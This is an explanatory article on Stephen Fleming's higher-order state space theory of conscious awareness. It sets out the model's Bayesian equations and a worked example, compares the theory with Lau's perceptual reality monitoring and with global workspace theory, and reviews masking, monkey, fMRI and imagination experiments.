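# Stephen Fleming's higher-order state space theory of conscious awareness

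## What are higher-order theories of consciousness, and what had Lau proposed?

Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London, published the higher-order state space theory (HOSS) of conscious awareness in 2020. He argues that statements such as "I am aware of an apple" come from an inference the brain makes about its own model of what it perceives. HOSS is one of the higher-order theories, which hold that a perception is conscious only if the perceiver also represents, in some form, that they are having it. The most similar theory is perceptual reality monitoring (PRM), proposed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) draws on both theories for its list of features that might indicate consciousness in an AI system.

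### Experience and reports of experience

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. An experience is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like for the subject to have it. Butlin and colleagues explain the term mainly by examples because it is hard to define in other words. Seeing a screen, hearing birdsong and feeling an itch are conscious experiences. Hormone regulation and much of the processing behind ordinary vision happen without any experience. In masking experiments, for instance, a shape flashes on a screen and a second shape immediately follows. People may not experience the first shape, yet it can still speed up their response to a later stimulus.

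An awareness report is a statement or button press by which a person says whether they were aware of something. Researchers start from these reports because nobody can observe another person's experience. *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* (Jannati and Di Lollo, 2012) describes a strict view on which experimenters only ever study people's judgments about their own awareness, not awareness itself. Those judgments can go wrong, as when a cautious person answers "no" to a faint flash that they did experience. Reporting also takes attention, memory and a decision, and researchers can mistake the brain activity behind these in a scan for activity that belongs to the experience. An explanation of awareness reports therefore needs a further argument before it can count as an explanation of phenomenal consciousness.

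### Representing a representation

A visual representation of a red apple is first-order because it concerns something in the world, while a belief that one has that representation is higher-order because it concerns another representation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the continuous history of higher-order theories began with three philosophers. David Armstrong (1968) held that we perceive our own mental states, and David Rosenthal (1986) held that we have thoughts about them. Peter Carruthers (1996) required only a disposition to have such a thought.

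The main motivation for all these views is what philosophers call the simple argument:

1. If a mental state is conscious, its subject is aware of being in that state.
2. Being aware of something involves representing it.
3. So a conscious state requires its subject to represent that state, which takes a higher-order representation.

The first premise is close to common sense, since someone who is wholly unaware of seeing an apple does not consciously see it. The second premise fits the ordinary case, in which a person is aware of an apple by representing it. The argument's weak point, as Butlin and colleagues note, is that both premises must be true in the same sense of "aware". A critic can accept the first premise in a thin sense, in which being aware of an experience is just living through it. But living through an experience need not involve a second representation of that experience.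 The critic can then grant that people are aware of apples by representing them and deny that they are aware of their own experiences in the same way.

Higher-order theories face a regress if the higher-order state must itself be conscious, because it would then need a third state to make it so, and so on. Most higher-order theorists reply that the higher-order state is usually unconscious, so they posit it to explain consciousness and do not claim to find it by introspection. Critics, including the philosopher Ned Block, also object that a higher-order state might misdescribe the first-order state, or describe one that does not exist. Defenders answer that such errors seem to happen. In change blindness, people fail to notice a large change in an object and still seem to see its old feature, while their visual system registers the new one.

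### Discrimination and detection

Argument alone has not settled the matter, and over the past two decades neuroscientists have looked for evidence. Much of that evidence depends on the difference between discriminating a stimulus (was it on the left or the right?) and detecting it (was anything there?). In blindsight, which can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, some patients deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet they discriminate stimuli there far better than chance when an experimenter makes them choose between two answers. The extracts from Lau's work in Bownds (2006), *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, report accuracy above 80% in some cases, even though the patients believe that they are guessing.

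Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how ready they are to give a particular answer. Suppose that each trial produces an internal signal of strength x, which varies because the nervous system is noisy. When there is no stimulus, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When there is one, the curve keeps its width but its mean moves up to d′, the person's sensitivity. The person answers "yes" whenever x exceeds a criterion c. If H is the proportion of "yes" answers when the stimulus is present and F the proportion when it is absent, then

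d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Take a person with d′ = 1. With the criterion at 0.5, they answer "yes" on about 69% of trials with a stimulus and 31% of trials without. With the criterion at 1.5, the figures drop to about 31% and 7%. Reports of seeing have more than halved, though the signal and the person's sensitivity to it are exactly as before.

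The criterion matters more for detecting whether anything is there than for deciding between left and right. A person can decide between left and right by comparing the evidence for each, and a general rise in background activity affects both sides alike. But detection requires some standard for how much activity to expect when nothing is there.

### The masking experiment of 2006

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, looked for a milder version of blindsight in healthy people. A square or a diamond appeared briefly, followed by a mask that fitted closely around its outline. Participants first said which shape it was, then whether they had seen it or guessed. With this kind of mask, accuracy falls and then recovers as the delay between the onsets of target and mask grows, so a short delay and a long one can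 give the same accuracy. Participants identified the shape about equally well at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds they were more likely to say they had guessed.

Jannati and Di Lollo replicated the behavioural result with thirty students and 84 trials at each delay. Accuracy at 35 and 105 milliseconds did not differ detectably (p = .57), but reports of seeing were less frequent at the shorter delay (p < .005). Lau and Passingham also scanned their participants' brains. Activity in the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front and side of the brain, was higher at the longer delay, and no other region showed this difference. When they compared correct with incorrect answers instead, a wide network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas responded.

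Higher-order theorists count this against global workspace theory. Bernard Baars introduced that theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. It holds that a content is conscious when it is broadcast to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech. The workspace has a limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it. The theory's defenders point to ignition, the sudden and widespread brain activity that often appears some 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that people report seeing. In one experiment, van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to look to one place if they saw a weak stimulus and to another if they did not. Late prefrontal activity was strong when the animals responded as if they had seen something, even on trials with no stimulus. Workspace theorists take ignition to be the moment of broadcast, but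 Fleming later interpreted it differently.

Lau and Rosenthal, in *Empirical support for higher-order theories of conscious awareness*, argued that the masking result conflicts with a prediction of the workspace theory. Broadcast makes information available for many tasks, so a difference in awareness should come with a difference in performance. Ignition also depends on signal strength and attention, which both affect performance. Equal accuracy should therefore come with equal awareness, but in the experiment it did not. The argument also casts doubt on older evidence for the workspace. In most comparisons of seen and unseen stimuli, people also perform better on the seen ones, so the ignition recorded might reflect better performance rather than awareness.

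A workspace theorist has several answers. The experiment equated accuracy only on naming a shape, whereas broadcast makes information available to many systems, so a richer signal at 100 milliseconds might have helped with tasks that weren't tested. There is also direct reason to think the signals differed. According to Jannati and Di Lollo, at the short delay the target and mask fuse into a single image, and people work out the shape from four small dark triangles left uncovered at its edges. At the long delay they see the shape itself. When Jannati and Di Lollo used a display of dots in which people could rely on the same clue, the position of a missing dot, at every delay, the effect vanished. In two pairs of delays with equal accuracy, people also reported seeing the target about equally often. They also found that reports are easy to change, since switching the instruction from "actually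 saw" to "think that you saw" considerably increased the number of "seen" answers without affecting accuracy.

Response bias is the more general worry. When Balsdon and Azzopardi replicated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, the effect disappeared once they measured both performance and awareness with signal detection methods that remove the influence of the criterion. Phillips and Brown, in their review of Lau's *In Consciousness We Trust*, raise a different objection that would apply even to a perfect experiment. They point out that the capacity to perform tasks may be part of what consciousness is, in which case controlling for it would be like comparing how famous two people are while holding constant how many people recognise them.

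So the experiment does not refute the workspace theory. But the objection from bias assumes that the criterion only affects a person's willingness to press the button marked "seen". In Lau's theory, an earlier, automatic process applies a criterion that helps determine what the person experiences. If this is right, a shift in that criterion changes the experience itself and is not merely an artefact.

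### Perceptual reality monitoring

Lau set out perceptual reality monitoring in a 2019 preprint and at length in the book *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022). The theory starts from the problem that an animal can't safely believe every signal in its visual system, because neurons that normally signal a face or a red dot also fire for other reasons. Some of this firing is random noise, which in neurons that respond to faces can be as strong as their response to a real face. Some of it reflects memory. When people hold objects in mind for ten seconds in front of an empty screen, researchers can still identify those objects from activity in visual areas. Expecting, imagining and dreaming also activate the visual system from within.

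In Lau's theory, an automatic monitor in the prefrontal cortex sorts the signals. Michel, in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, calls it the discriminator, after a machine-learning design in which one network generates artificial examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The monitor probably relies mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far current activity rises above the usual background. It may also use how predictable a signal is and whether the person can control it, since a signal that changes with one's intentions is more likely to come from within.

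The monitor's output has two parts. One is a pointer, which, as in programming, is a symbol that gives the address of some information without copying it. The other is a label for the information stored there, such as "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This output is a higher-order representation because it is about a first-order representation. It does not have to describe the red dot again, since that description stays in the visual system.

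The output goes to the system that forms beliefs, where a "real" label creates a strong tendency to believe that there is a red dot. The tendency persists even when the person knows otherwise. Lau's *Is consciousness a battle between your beliefs and perceptions?* gives the example of a magic show, where the audience knows that the performer must be hiding somewhere, but it still looks as if the performer has vanished. A visual signal that never activates the monitor can still guide a guess, but the person is unaware of seeing anything and feels no inclination to believe the signal. For Lau, this is unconscious perception, and consciousness is the gate between perception and thought.

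Imagination fits the theory less well, because picturing a friend's face is a conscious experience even though nobody takes the face to be present. A defender can say that the monitor classifies imagery differently, which is why imagery feels different. The "real" label would then mark experiences that seem to present the world, and the theory would need something more to explain how imagery differs from having no experience at all.

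Michel uses the monitor's assumptions about noise to explain several findings. When the visual cortex is more excitable just before a trial, people more often report a stimulus that is not there. In discrimination tasks, they also give higher ratings of visibility and confidence, with no gain in accuracy. Both effects would be expected if the monitor did not adjust its standard to the higher background. In blindsight, damage lowers the background as well as the signal. A monitor that still assumed the old noise level would classify the weakened signals as noise, although they remain good enough to guide a choice. The explanations are economical, but each assumes whichever error in the noise estimate fits the result, too low when the cortex is more excitable and too high in blindsight. Measuring that estimate independently would provide a stricter test.

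None of this explains why seeing red feels as it does. Lau borrows quality space theory, which Rosenthal and others had developed, to explain that. The theory holds that red and green feel different because people can tell them apart, not the other way round, as is usually assumed. The harder it is for a person to distinguish two colours, the more alike the experiences of them are. Each colour therefore has a place in a space of similarities, with red near pink and far from green, and on this account what it is like to see red depends on where red lies in that space.

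The pointers provide the link to the monitor. In the visual cortex, similar stimuli activate overlapping groups of neurons, so similar colours have similar addresses. A mechanism that refers to activity by its address therefore carries information about which experiences are alike, without needing a separate description of each. Michel illustrates this with a robot whose red and blue sensors give nearly the same signal. Its monitor would point to the same address for both, and the robot could report that it knows other people call the surfaces "red" and "blue", but that they are the same to it. Phillips and Brown find the proposal promising but unfinished. Lau gives little detail about the monitor's computations and does not specify whether it labels single neurons, groups of neurons or whole stages of processing. Smell is also a harder case, because the brain does not lay out odours as neatly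 as it does visual features.

Fleming came to these questions from research on metacognition, the capacity to monitor and assess one's own mental processes. In studies from 2012 and 2014, he and his colleagues had linked the prefrontal cortex to how accurately people judge their own perceptual decisions. In his 2020 paper, *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, he turned to how people judge whether they are aware of anything.

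## How does Fleming's model work, and what does it say awareness requires?

In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, Fleming (2020) asks what the brain computes when a person decides between "I am aware of X" and "I am unaware of X". He leaves aside whether people also have experiences that they can't report. His central hypothesis is that awareness is a higher-order state in the brain's generative model of what it perceives.

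A generative model is an internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensory data. An apple tends to produce one pattern of activity in the visual system and an orange another. A brain that has learned these tendencies can use Bayes' rule, or something close to it, to infer from the pattern which fruit is probably there. Predictive coding is one proposal for how neurons might do this. Higher levels of the visual system send down predictions for "apple" and "orange", lower levels send back the errors in those predictions, and over time the system settles on the cause that best explains the data. Fleming adds a level at the top that represents whether there is any perceptual content at all.

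### Why awareness states are simple and abstract

Fleming infers the properties of this top level from the reports it has to support. Reports of visibility vary along a single scale, from absent to present, so he thinks the state behind them is simple. He also considers it abstract, because it does not encode what the person saw. An experimenter can show people one display and ask whether they saw a word, a number or anything at all, and they can answer each question on the same scale. Their answers are therefore decisions about a much richer perceptual model, which is why Fleming calls them metacognitive. He adds that "absent" or "unseen" would describe the low end of the scale more accurately than "unaware", because someone who answers "no" is still aware of seeing nothing.

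Suppose the possible stimuli are a circle and a square. A brain could keep four separate states: aware of a circle, aware of a square, unaware of a circle and unaware of a square. Or it could use one variable for the shape and another for whether anything is there. Using separate variables in this way is called factorisation, and Fleming argues that awareness states must be factorised if people can apply them to any content.

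The factorisation is asymmetric, with a vast number of perceptual states under "present" and only one, or very few, under "absent". Being aware of a circle differs from being aware of a square, but being unaware of one is much the same as being unaware of the other, because neither state has any content. Fleming's explanation of ignition depends on this asymmetry.

### The equations

The model has three variables. The awareness state A is either present or absent, and the brain assigns a probability to each. The perceptual state W is either w0 (no content) or one of the contents w1 to wN. The sensory data X are a list of numbers that represent how strongly the input activates each feature.

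Run forwards, the model generates data from the top down. If A is absent, W must be w0. If A is present, W is one of the contents. W then determines the average value of X, and noise scatters the actual value around that average in a bell curve. To perceive something, the brain has to go in the opposite direction, from X to its causes. For the question "present or absent?", the calculation is

P(A|X) ∝ P(A) Σ_W P(W|A) P(X|W).

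P(A) is the prior, the probability of presence or absence before the data arrive. P(W|A) is how probable each perceptual state is if A has that value, and P(X|W) is how probable the data are given that perceptual state. The sum over W adds up the support from every content, so the answer does not depend on which content it is. The sign ∝ means that the results for "present" and "absent" still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The matching calculation for content sums over A instead:

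P(W|X) ∝ P(X|W) Σ_A P(A) P(W|A).

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Fleming. There are two possible stimuli and two features. X averages (0, 0) when there is no stimulus, (2, 0) for the first stimulus and (0, 2) for the second, with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature. The prior probability that a stimulus is present is 0.5, and the two stimuli are equally likely, so the priors on W are 0.5 for absence and 0.25 for each stimulus.

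The bell curve gives each state a likelihood proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from X to the state's average. When X = (0, 0), the distance is 0 from absence and 2 from each stimulus, so the likelihoods are 1, 0.135 and 0.135. Multiplying them by the priors gives 0.5, 0.034 and 0.034, so the probability of absence is 0.5/0.568, or about 88%. When X = (2.34, 0), the same steps give 0.032 for absence, 0.236 for the first stimulus and 0.002 for the second, so the probability of presence is also about 88%.

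The Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence measures how much the data have changed a belief. For each possible state, one divides the new probability by the old one, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by the new probability, then adds up the results across states. The total is measured in nats and is zero if the belief has not changed.

| Sensory data X | Probability of presence | Odds of first stimulus over second | Update at A (nats) | Update at W (nats) |
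|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 12% | 1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 36% | 7 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| (2.34, 0) | 88% | 108 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The top and bottom rows are equally decisive about whether anything is there. In both, one answer goes from 50% to 88%, and the update at A is 0.33 nats. The updates at W differ because learning that something is there usually comes with learning what it is. In general,

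update at W = update at A + P(present|X) × update about which content it is.

In the bottom row, the odds between the two stimuli go from 1:1 to 108:1, an update of 0.64 nats. Weighted by the 88% probability of presence, this adds 0.56 to the 0.33 at A. In the top row, the odds between the stimuli don't change and absence has only one state under it, so nothing is added. The gap can be much larger with more possible contents. For N equally likely contents, the update about content can be as large as the logarithm of N, which is 0.69 nats for two contents and 4.6 for a hundred.

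The middle row resembles blindsight, in that the model can discriminate between the stimuli without detecting one. It rates "absent" as more likely than "present", but in a forced choice between the stimuli it would select the first with 88% confidence.

### Fleming's simulations and his reading of ignition

Fleming simulated a similar task, in which the stimuli were gratings tilted left or right and each feature measured the evidence for one tilt. The probability of "seen" rose smoothly as the two features became stronger. Confidence about the tilt depended on the difference between them, and it still varied among inputs the model would probably class as unseen.

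He then calculated the K-L updates, using even priors at both levels. The updates at W were much larger for "seen" decisions than for "unseen" ones, while those at A were about the same size for both. To simulate a masking experiment, he treated a longer delay between the target and the mask as an increase in sensory precision (the inverse of the noise expected from a sensory channel). As precision increased, "seen" decisions became more frequent and the difference between "seen" and "unseen" updates grew at W, but the updates at A remained fairly symmetrical.

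Fleming suggests that researchers observe this gap as ignition. In predictive coding, neural activity reflects prediction error, so a larger change of belief should produce more activity. "Seen" decisions involve larger changes across the many perceptual states, so they should produce more activity across the whole network. *Tutorial 1*, a Neuromatch Academy lesson on consciousness by Fleming, Dumas and colleagues, calls these bursts of activity by-products of the inference. On this reading, ignition does not broadcast the content to the rest of the brain.

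The simulation shows that such an inference could produce an ignition-like difference, but not that it does so in the brain. Fleming describes K-L divergence as only a rough proxy for activity. His model has no time course, so it can't explain why ignition is sudden or why it comes a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus. It also doesn't specify where in the brain the perceptual states are.

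The result also depends on what the person expects. Suppose the prior probability of a stimulus in the worked example were 90% instead of 50%. Becoming 88% sure that nothing was there would then take an update of about 1.67 nats at W, while becoming 88% sure that something was there would take at most 0.61. Fleming likewise notes that a missing grating causes a large prediction error in someone who strongly expected one. His account therefore implies that a surprising absence could produce more activity than an expected stimulus.

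### What the hierarchy adds

Fleming built on a 2014 model by King and Dehaene, in which "absent" is one more category alongside "left" and "right". He added a level above these categories, which he calls a "seemingly minor change in architecture" with important consequences for ignition. But in the basic model, the extra level doesn't change any of the probabilities. Each perceptual state belongs to only one value of A, since w0 always means absence and every other state always means presence. A flat model with priors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on its three categories therefore gives the same probabilities and K-L updates for W. Adding the probabilities of the two stimuli also gives the same probability of presence.

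The choice of priors can hide this. Fleming's "flat priors" are split evenly between presence and absence, and then evenly among the contents, so the tutorial's code produces 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. But when the tutorial introduces a model without the higher level, it gives each of the three categories a prior of one third. With those priors, the probability of presence in the worked example with X = (1, 0) would rise from 36% to 53%, changing the favoured answer from "absent" to "present". The asymmetry in the updates would also vanish for equally decisive beliefs. Becoming 88% sure of absence would take an update of 0.65 nats, as would becoming 88% sure of one stimulus, if the remaining probability were divided equally. So the asymmetry in the simulations comes from giving absence as much prior probability as all the contents together. The hierarchy makes that a natural choice, but a model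 without the higher level could use the same priors.

HOSS's distinctive claim is that the brain has a separate, explicit variable for presence. Fleming's definitions support this interpretation, because he makes A part of the generative model, so that "present" sends predictions down to the perceptual states. A flat system could add up its probabilities when asked whether something was present, but it would have no such state. If the variable exists, it should have its own neural activity, similar in strength for presence and absence. Damage to it might also change awareness reports while leaving discrimination intact. A separate variable would also be useful, because someone who learned that stimuli had become rare could adjust one probability instead of one for every possible content. Choices and confidence ratings alone can't show whether the brain works this way, at least with the basic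 form of the model.

### Reports and experience

Fleming offers a modest and a strong reading of HOSS. He describes himself as having the modest goal of setting out the computations behind reports about awareness. On this reading, HOSS explains how people judge that they are aware of something, and it could be correct even if experience itself depended on something else. On the strong reading, awareness and reports about it depend on shared brain mechanisms, which makes HOSS a higher-order theory of consciousness, close to Lau's.

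On the modest reading, the model sets out to explain only reports, so it is no objection that it explains nothing more. Fleming considers reports a useful place to start. The strong reading needs an argument beyond the simulations, because their results would be the same if the inference happened after the experience and merely described it. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, cite Fleming's paper when they warn that reports are not transparent recordings of an inner state. They want a theory of consciousness to explain, among other things, why red seems more similar to orange than to blue and how a pain hurts. The awareness state can't explain either by itself, because it is the same for every colour and every pain.

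On the strong reading of the theory, Fleming considers inference about a higher-order state necessary for awareness but perhaps not sufficient. The top level carries almost no detail, so the first-order states must contribute to what the experience is like. He calls this a variant of "joint determination", the view that both levels together determine the experience. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), he illustrated sparse theories of this kind with an apple. The visual system already represents the apple as red and round, and the higher-order state only has to point to that representation and mark it as strong and reliable. In a rich theory, the higher-order state would instead copy the redness and roundness.

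Fleming leaves open how much detail the higher level has and allows for a range of intermediate views. The evidence is thin, and Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, say it is poorly understood how many dimensions higher-order representations have and how they are built. Fleming's essential point is that the brain treats what is there and whether the person has seen it as separate causes of its sensory data.

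Although HOSS is a metacognitive account of awareness, it does not require a person to reflect on their perception or hold it in working memory, the short-term store that people use for reasoning and planning. Messages can pass between the levels automatically, without the person having deliberate access to them. This makes HOSS compatible with theories on which someone can have an experience without thinking about it.

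### Precision and the dark room

The simulations assume that the brain knows how noisy its senses are, but a real brain would have to estimate this. Fleming illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which a person in a dark room is told that there might have been a faint flash of light. Their eyes are open in one condition and closed in the other, but activity in the early visual areas is identical. With their eyes closed, the person can be sure that they saw nothing. Since the visual activity is the same in both conditions, this certainty must come from the bodily sense that their eyes are shut. Fleming treats this sense as information about precision, because a person expects a more precise visual signal with their eyes open.

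But low precision alone is not enough to produce that certainty. If the person only trusted the visual signal less, their belief would stay near its prior, so someone who began at 50% would still be unsure. Fleming suggests connecting precision to A, which could explain the certainty. If being aware of a flash normally goes with a precise signal, a cue that the signal can't be precise is evidence against awareness. The awareness state might then have two dimensions, one for whether something could be seen and one for whether it is.

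A second dimension would also help with an ambiguity in the answer "no". A person may have been watching closely and noticed that the screen was empty, or their attention may have lapsed, so that they would have missed a stimulus anyway. Mazor and Fleming (2020), in *Distinguishing absence of awareness from awareness of absence*, call the first case awareness of absence and the second absence of awareness. They argue that awareness of absence depends on a person's belief that they would have seen the stimulus if it had been there. Standard signal detection models can't represent this difference, because they treat both cases as a high probability that there was no stimulus. The basic form of A doesn't represent it either, since its only values are present and absent.

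Beliefs about attention therefore help the brain decide whether it is aware of something. Rorot (2021) emphasises in *Bayesian theories of consciousness* that these beliefs alone do not determine the answer in HOSS. A person can be confident that they are paying attention and still see nothing.

### Learning to represent presence

Fleming thinks that brains may have to learn awareness states. A child would need a perceptual model that could distinguish apples from oranges and circles from squares before the child's brain could abstract what all these perceptions share, which is that something is there. Learning this might take a long time. The computation is also demanding, because the brain has to add up the evidence over every possible content, and a realistic perceptual model has an enormous number of them. Fleming concludes that such states "may be rare in most cognitive systems", and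 Rorot notes that this requirement could limit which systems count as conscious.

This invites the objection that HOSS denies awareness to infants and many animals, since a newborn or a fish might have a working perceptual model without a separate state for presence. On the modest reading, they couldn't judge whether they are aware of something, but they might still have experiences. The objection applies to the strong reading, on which they would perceive their surroundings without being conscious of them. Anyone confident that newborns feel pain has reason to doubt that reading, or at least to doubt that the higher-order state takes long to learn.

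A defender of the strong reading can reply that the required state is very simple and needs no language, working memory or concept of experience. Fleming draws on recordings from monkeys trained to report presence and absence, so he does not reserve awareness states for humans. But the requirement must still exclude a smoke alarm, which distinguishes presence from absence but lacks a rich perceptual model from which to abstract that distinction. The 2020 paper does not specify how rich the model must be, or how much experience a brain needs before it can make the abstraction. Without those answers, HOSS can't predict at what age or in which species awareness begins.

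## How does the theory differ from its rivals, and what have experiments found?

HOSS makes clearer predictions about adult brains than about infants or fish. Its most distinctive prediction is about what the brain does when a person decides that nothing is there. It also differs from rival theories on how people tell seeing from imagining, what attention contributes to awareness, and how much detail a higher-order state contains. Few experiments have set out to test HOSS, so most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims.

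### Deciding that nothing is there

Global workspace theory links consciousness to the broadcast of information, in which the prefrontal cortex plays a large part. Fleming argues that, on this theory, the prefrontal cortex should show little activity when a person sees nothing, because no stimulus has entered the workspace. In HOSS, the brain infers absence just as it infers presence. Fleming therefore expects deciding that a stimulus is absent to produce similar activity to deciding that one is present at the theory's top level, which he thinks may lie in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

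His main evidence comes from recordings in two rhesus monkeys, which Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder first published in 2012, eight years before HOSS. *Comparison of abstract decision encoding in the monkey prefrontal cortex* (Merten and Nieder, 2013) describes the task again and compares the results with those from two other frontal areas. On half of the trials, a faint grey shape appeared for a tenth of a second. After a 2.7-second delay, a coloured square told the monkey how to answer. Red meant releasing a lever if there had been a shape and holding on if there had not, while blue reversed the rule. During the delay, the monkey therefore had to remember its decision but could not yet plan a movement.

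Late in the delay, 128 of the 708 prefrontal neurons encoded the monkey's decision. Of these, 104 changed their firing more for "yes" and 24 more for "no". The "no" neurons responded both when the screen had been empty and when the monkey had missed a shape, so they followed the decision rather than the stimulus. HOSS requires this kind of active signal for absence.

The signal was less symmetrical than Fleming suggests, however. He describes the responses to presence and absence as similar in timing and strength, but "yes" neurons outnumbered "no" neurons by more than four to one, and virtually all the decision neurons in the first few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus were "yes" neurons. Because the "no" neurons appeared only later, workspace theorists can reply that the monkey's decision that nothing was there is itself something to remember and use, so it could enter the workspace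 like any other content. Merten and Nieder also point to an earlier experiment by de Lafuente and Romo, in which monkeys could turn their decision directly into a movement. No neurons actively signalled absence in that experiment, so such neurons may depend on having to hold an abstract decision in mind. An early signal for absence would be harder for the workspace theory to explain.

Fleming cites human evidence from *An fMRI study of the neural correlates of graded visual perception* (Christensen, Ramsoy and colleagues, 2006). Participants rated briefly presented stimuli as clear, vague or not seen during functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Clear experiences came with activity in a wide network that included the parietal and prefrontal cortex. According to Fleming, presence and absence produced symmetrical activity at the front of the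 prefrontal cortex when compared with vague experiences.

But Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, point out that activity in this area was lower for both clear and absent experiences than for vague ones. They suggest that the area might simply track confidence, since people may be less sure of an answer in the middle of the scale. The result also fits poorly with HOSS. In Fleming's model, the awareness state changes most when the evidence is decisive and least when it is ambiguous, so if activity reflects the size of that change, vague experiences should produce the least activity.

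Mazor, Friston and Fleming looked for differences between detection and discrimination in an fMRI experiment. The 35 participants decided which way a grating was tilted in some blocks, and whether there was a grating or only visual noise in others. Accuracy was almost the same in both tasks, at 76% and 75%, and participants rated their confidence after each answer. In the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, activity during detection was highest when confidence was very low or very high. This U-shaped pattern was similar for "yes" and "no" answers, and it was missing in the discrimination task.

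The result fits the idea that detection uses an additional process that treats presence and absence alike. It fits Fleming's simulations less well, because they predict that updates to the awareness state grow with confidence, not that they are large at both ends. In their planned analysis, the researchers looked for a linear difference between the tasks and found none, so the U-shape needs a planned replication. They also compared three computational models with the data, not including HOSS, and none explained all the results.

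HOSS also requires the brain to represent presence separately from content. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* (Barnett, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) examined this by reanalysing two existing data sets. In one, 17 people identified squares and diamonds and rated how clearly they had seen them, while sensors recorded their brains' magnetic fields. In the other, 29 people did a similar task in an fMRI scanner with pictures of a rooster, a fish, a watering can and a football. The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish high from low visibility using brain activity for animals, then tested it on activity for objects, and vice versa. The program performed above chance using activity from visual, parietal and frontal areas. In the magnetic recordings, adjacent visibility ratings had similar patterns of activity, whichever shape people saw.

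Factorisation would predict this, but so would several other ideas. Barnett and colleagues say that attention could provide a signal of this kind, because it can make any stimulus more vivid. A workspace theorist could also expect broadcast to produce a similar signal whatever its content. The researchers found no additional information about visibility specific to particular contents, but their fMRI data were not very sensitive to content. Even for clearly seen pictures, the program could use activity in visual areas to tell animals from objects with only 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The study therefore supports one component of HOSS but does not test the whole theory.

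If inactivating the neurons behind the awareness state changed reports of awareness but not discrimination, that would be more direct evidence for HOSS. But Fleming says it should not be surprising if this effect isn't found, because other parts of a flexible prefrontal network might take over. A negative result would therefore be weaker evidence against HOSS than a positive result would be for it.

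Fleming's other objection to the workspace theory, which he takes from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, is that broadcasting information does not explain how a system can report its own awareness. Broadcasting information about an apple allows a system to say that there is an apple, but that information includes nothing about whether the system is *aware* of the apple. HOSS adds a state that could provide this information. Workspace theorists can reply that their theory explains which contents become conscious, and that reporting one's awareness may need a further mechanism. HOSS could then supplement the workspace theory instead of replacing it.

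Graziano's point also raises a question for HOSS, since "something is present" is not obviously the same as "I see something". If a light flashes in Fleming's dark room while the person's eyes are shut, the basic model can't represent the flash, which is another reason to link awareness to precision.

### Telling seeing from imagining

Perceptual reality monitoring (PRM) is the closest relative of the higher-order state space theory (HOSS). PRM's monitor sorts signals by their source, whereas the awareness state in HOSS records only whether there is any content. A vivid mental image could therefore count as "present" in HOSS, which would help to explain why imagining an apple is a conscious experience, but not how the person knows that the apple isn't real. PRM can explain how the person knows this, but has difficulty explaining why imagining the apple is conscious.

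HOSS also has a separate state for absence, which evidence can support. PRM needs no such state, because in that theory a person sees nothing if the monitor does not class any signal as real. Lau offers a fuller condition for consciousness than Fleming, who proposes only a necessary one.

Experiments on imagination go back to 1910, when Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects there. They all mistook the pictures for their own imagination. Psychologists have often concluded that the brain discounts signals that match what a person intends to imagine.

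Dijkstra and Fleming tested this idea online in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). Participants imagined a tilted grating while watching flickering noise. On the tenth and last trial, a faint real grating gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants rated the vividness of their imagery and then said whether a real grating had appeared. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real gratings might appear would start looking for them.

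Dijkstra and Fleming compared three models. In simplified form, let X be the strength of the signal from the screen and V the strength of the imagined signal when both have the same tilt. People answer "real" if the relevant quantity exceeds a threshold:

- If the brain keeps the two sources apart, the relevant quantity is X.
- If it discounts what the person meant to imagine, the quantity is X − V.
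- If it mixes the sources, the quantity is X + V, which also determines how vivid the imagery seems.

Of the 272 participants in the final sample, 41% judged the grating real when it matched their imagery, compared with 25% when it did not. In the matching condition, people who answered "real" also rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not (3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2). Of the three models, only mixing predicts both results.

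Participants might have confused the questions and rated the real grating instead of their imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment with 339 people in which no grating appeared. Those who wrongly reported one had again rated their imagery as more vivid than the others had (2.8 compared with 2.3). *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) had found a similar effect with a different design, in which imagining a grating made people more likely to report a faint one if the two matched.

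These results suggest that people judge reality by the strength of a mixed signal, which fits PRM's emphasis on signal-to-noise ratio. They count against the idea that the monitor might use control over the signal as a cue, because deliberately imagining the grating made participants more likely to call it real. HOSS can also accommodate the mixing, because the awareness state adds up evidence from any source, but it would need something more to sort experiences into real and imagined. Dijkstra and Fleming connect their findings to higher-order theories in general, but a first-order theory could also predict them if the final decision simply depended on the strength of visual activity.

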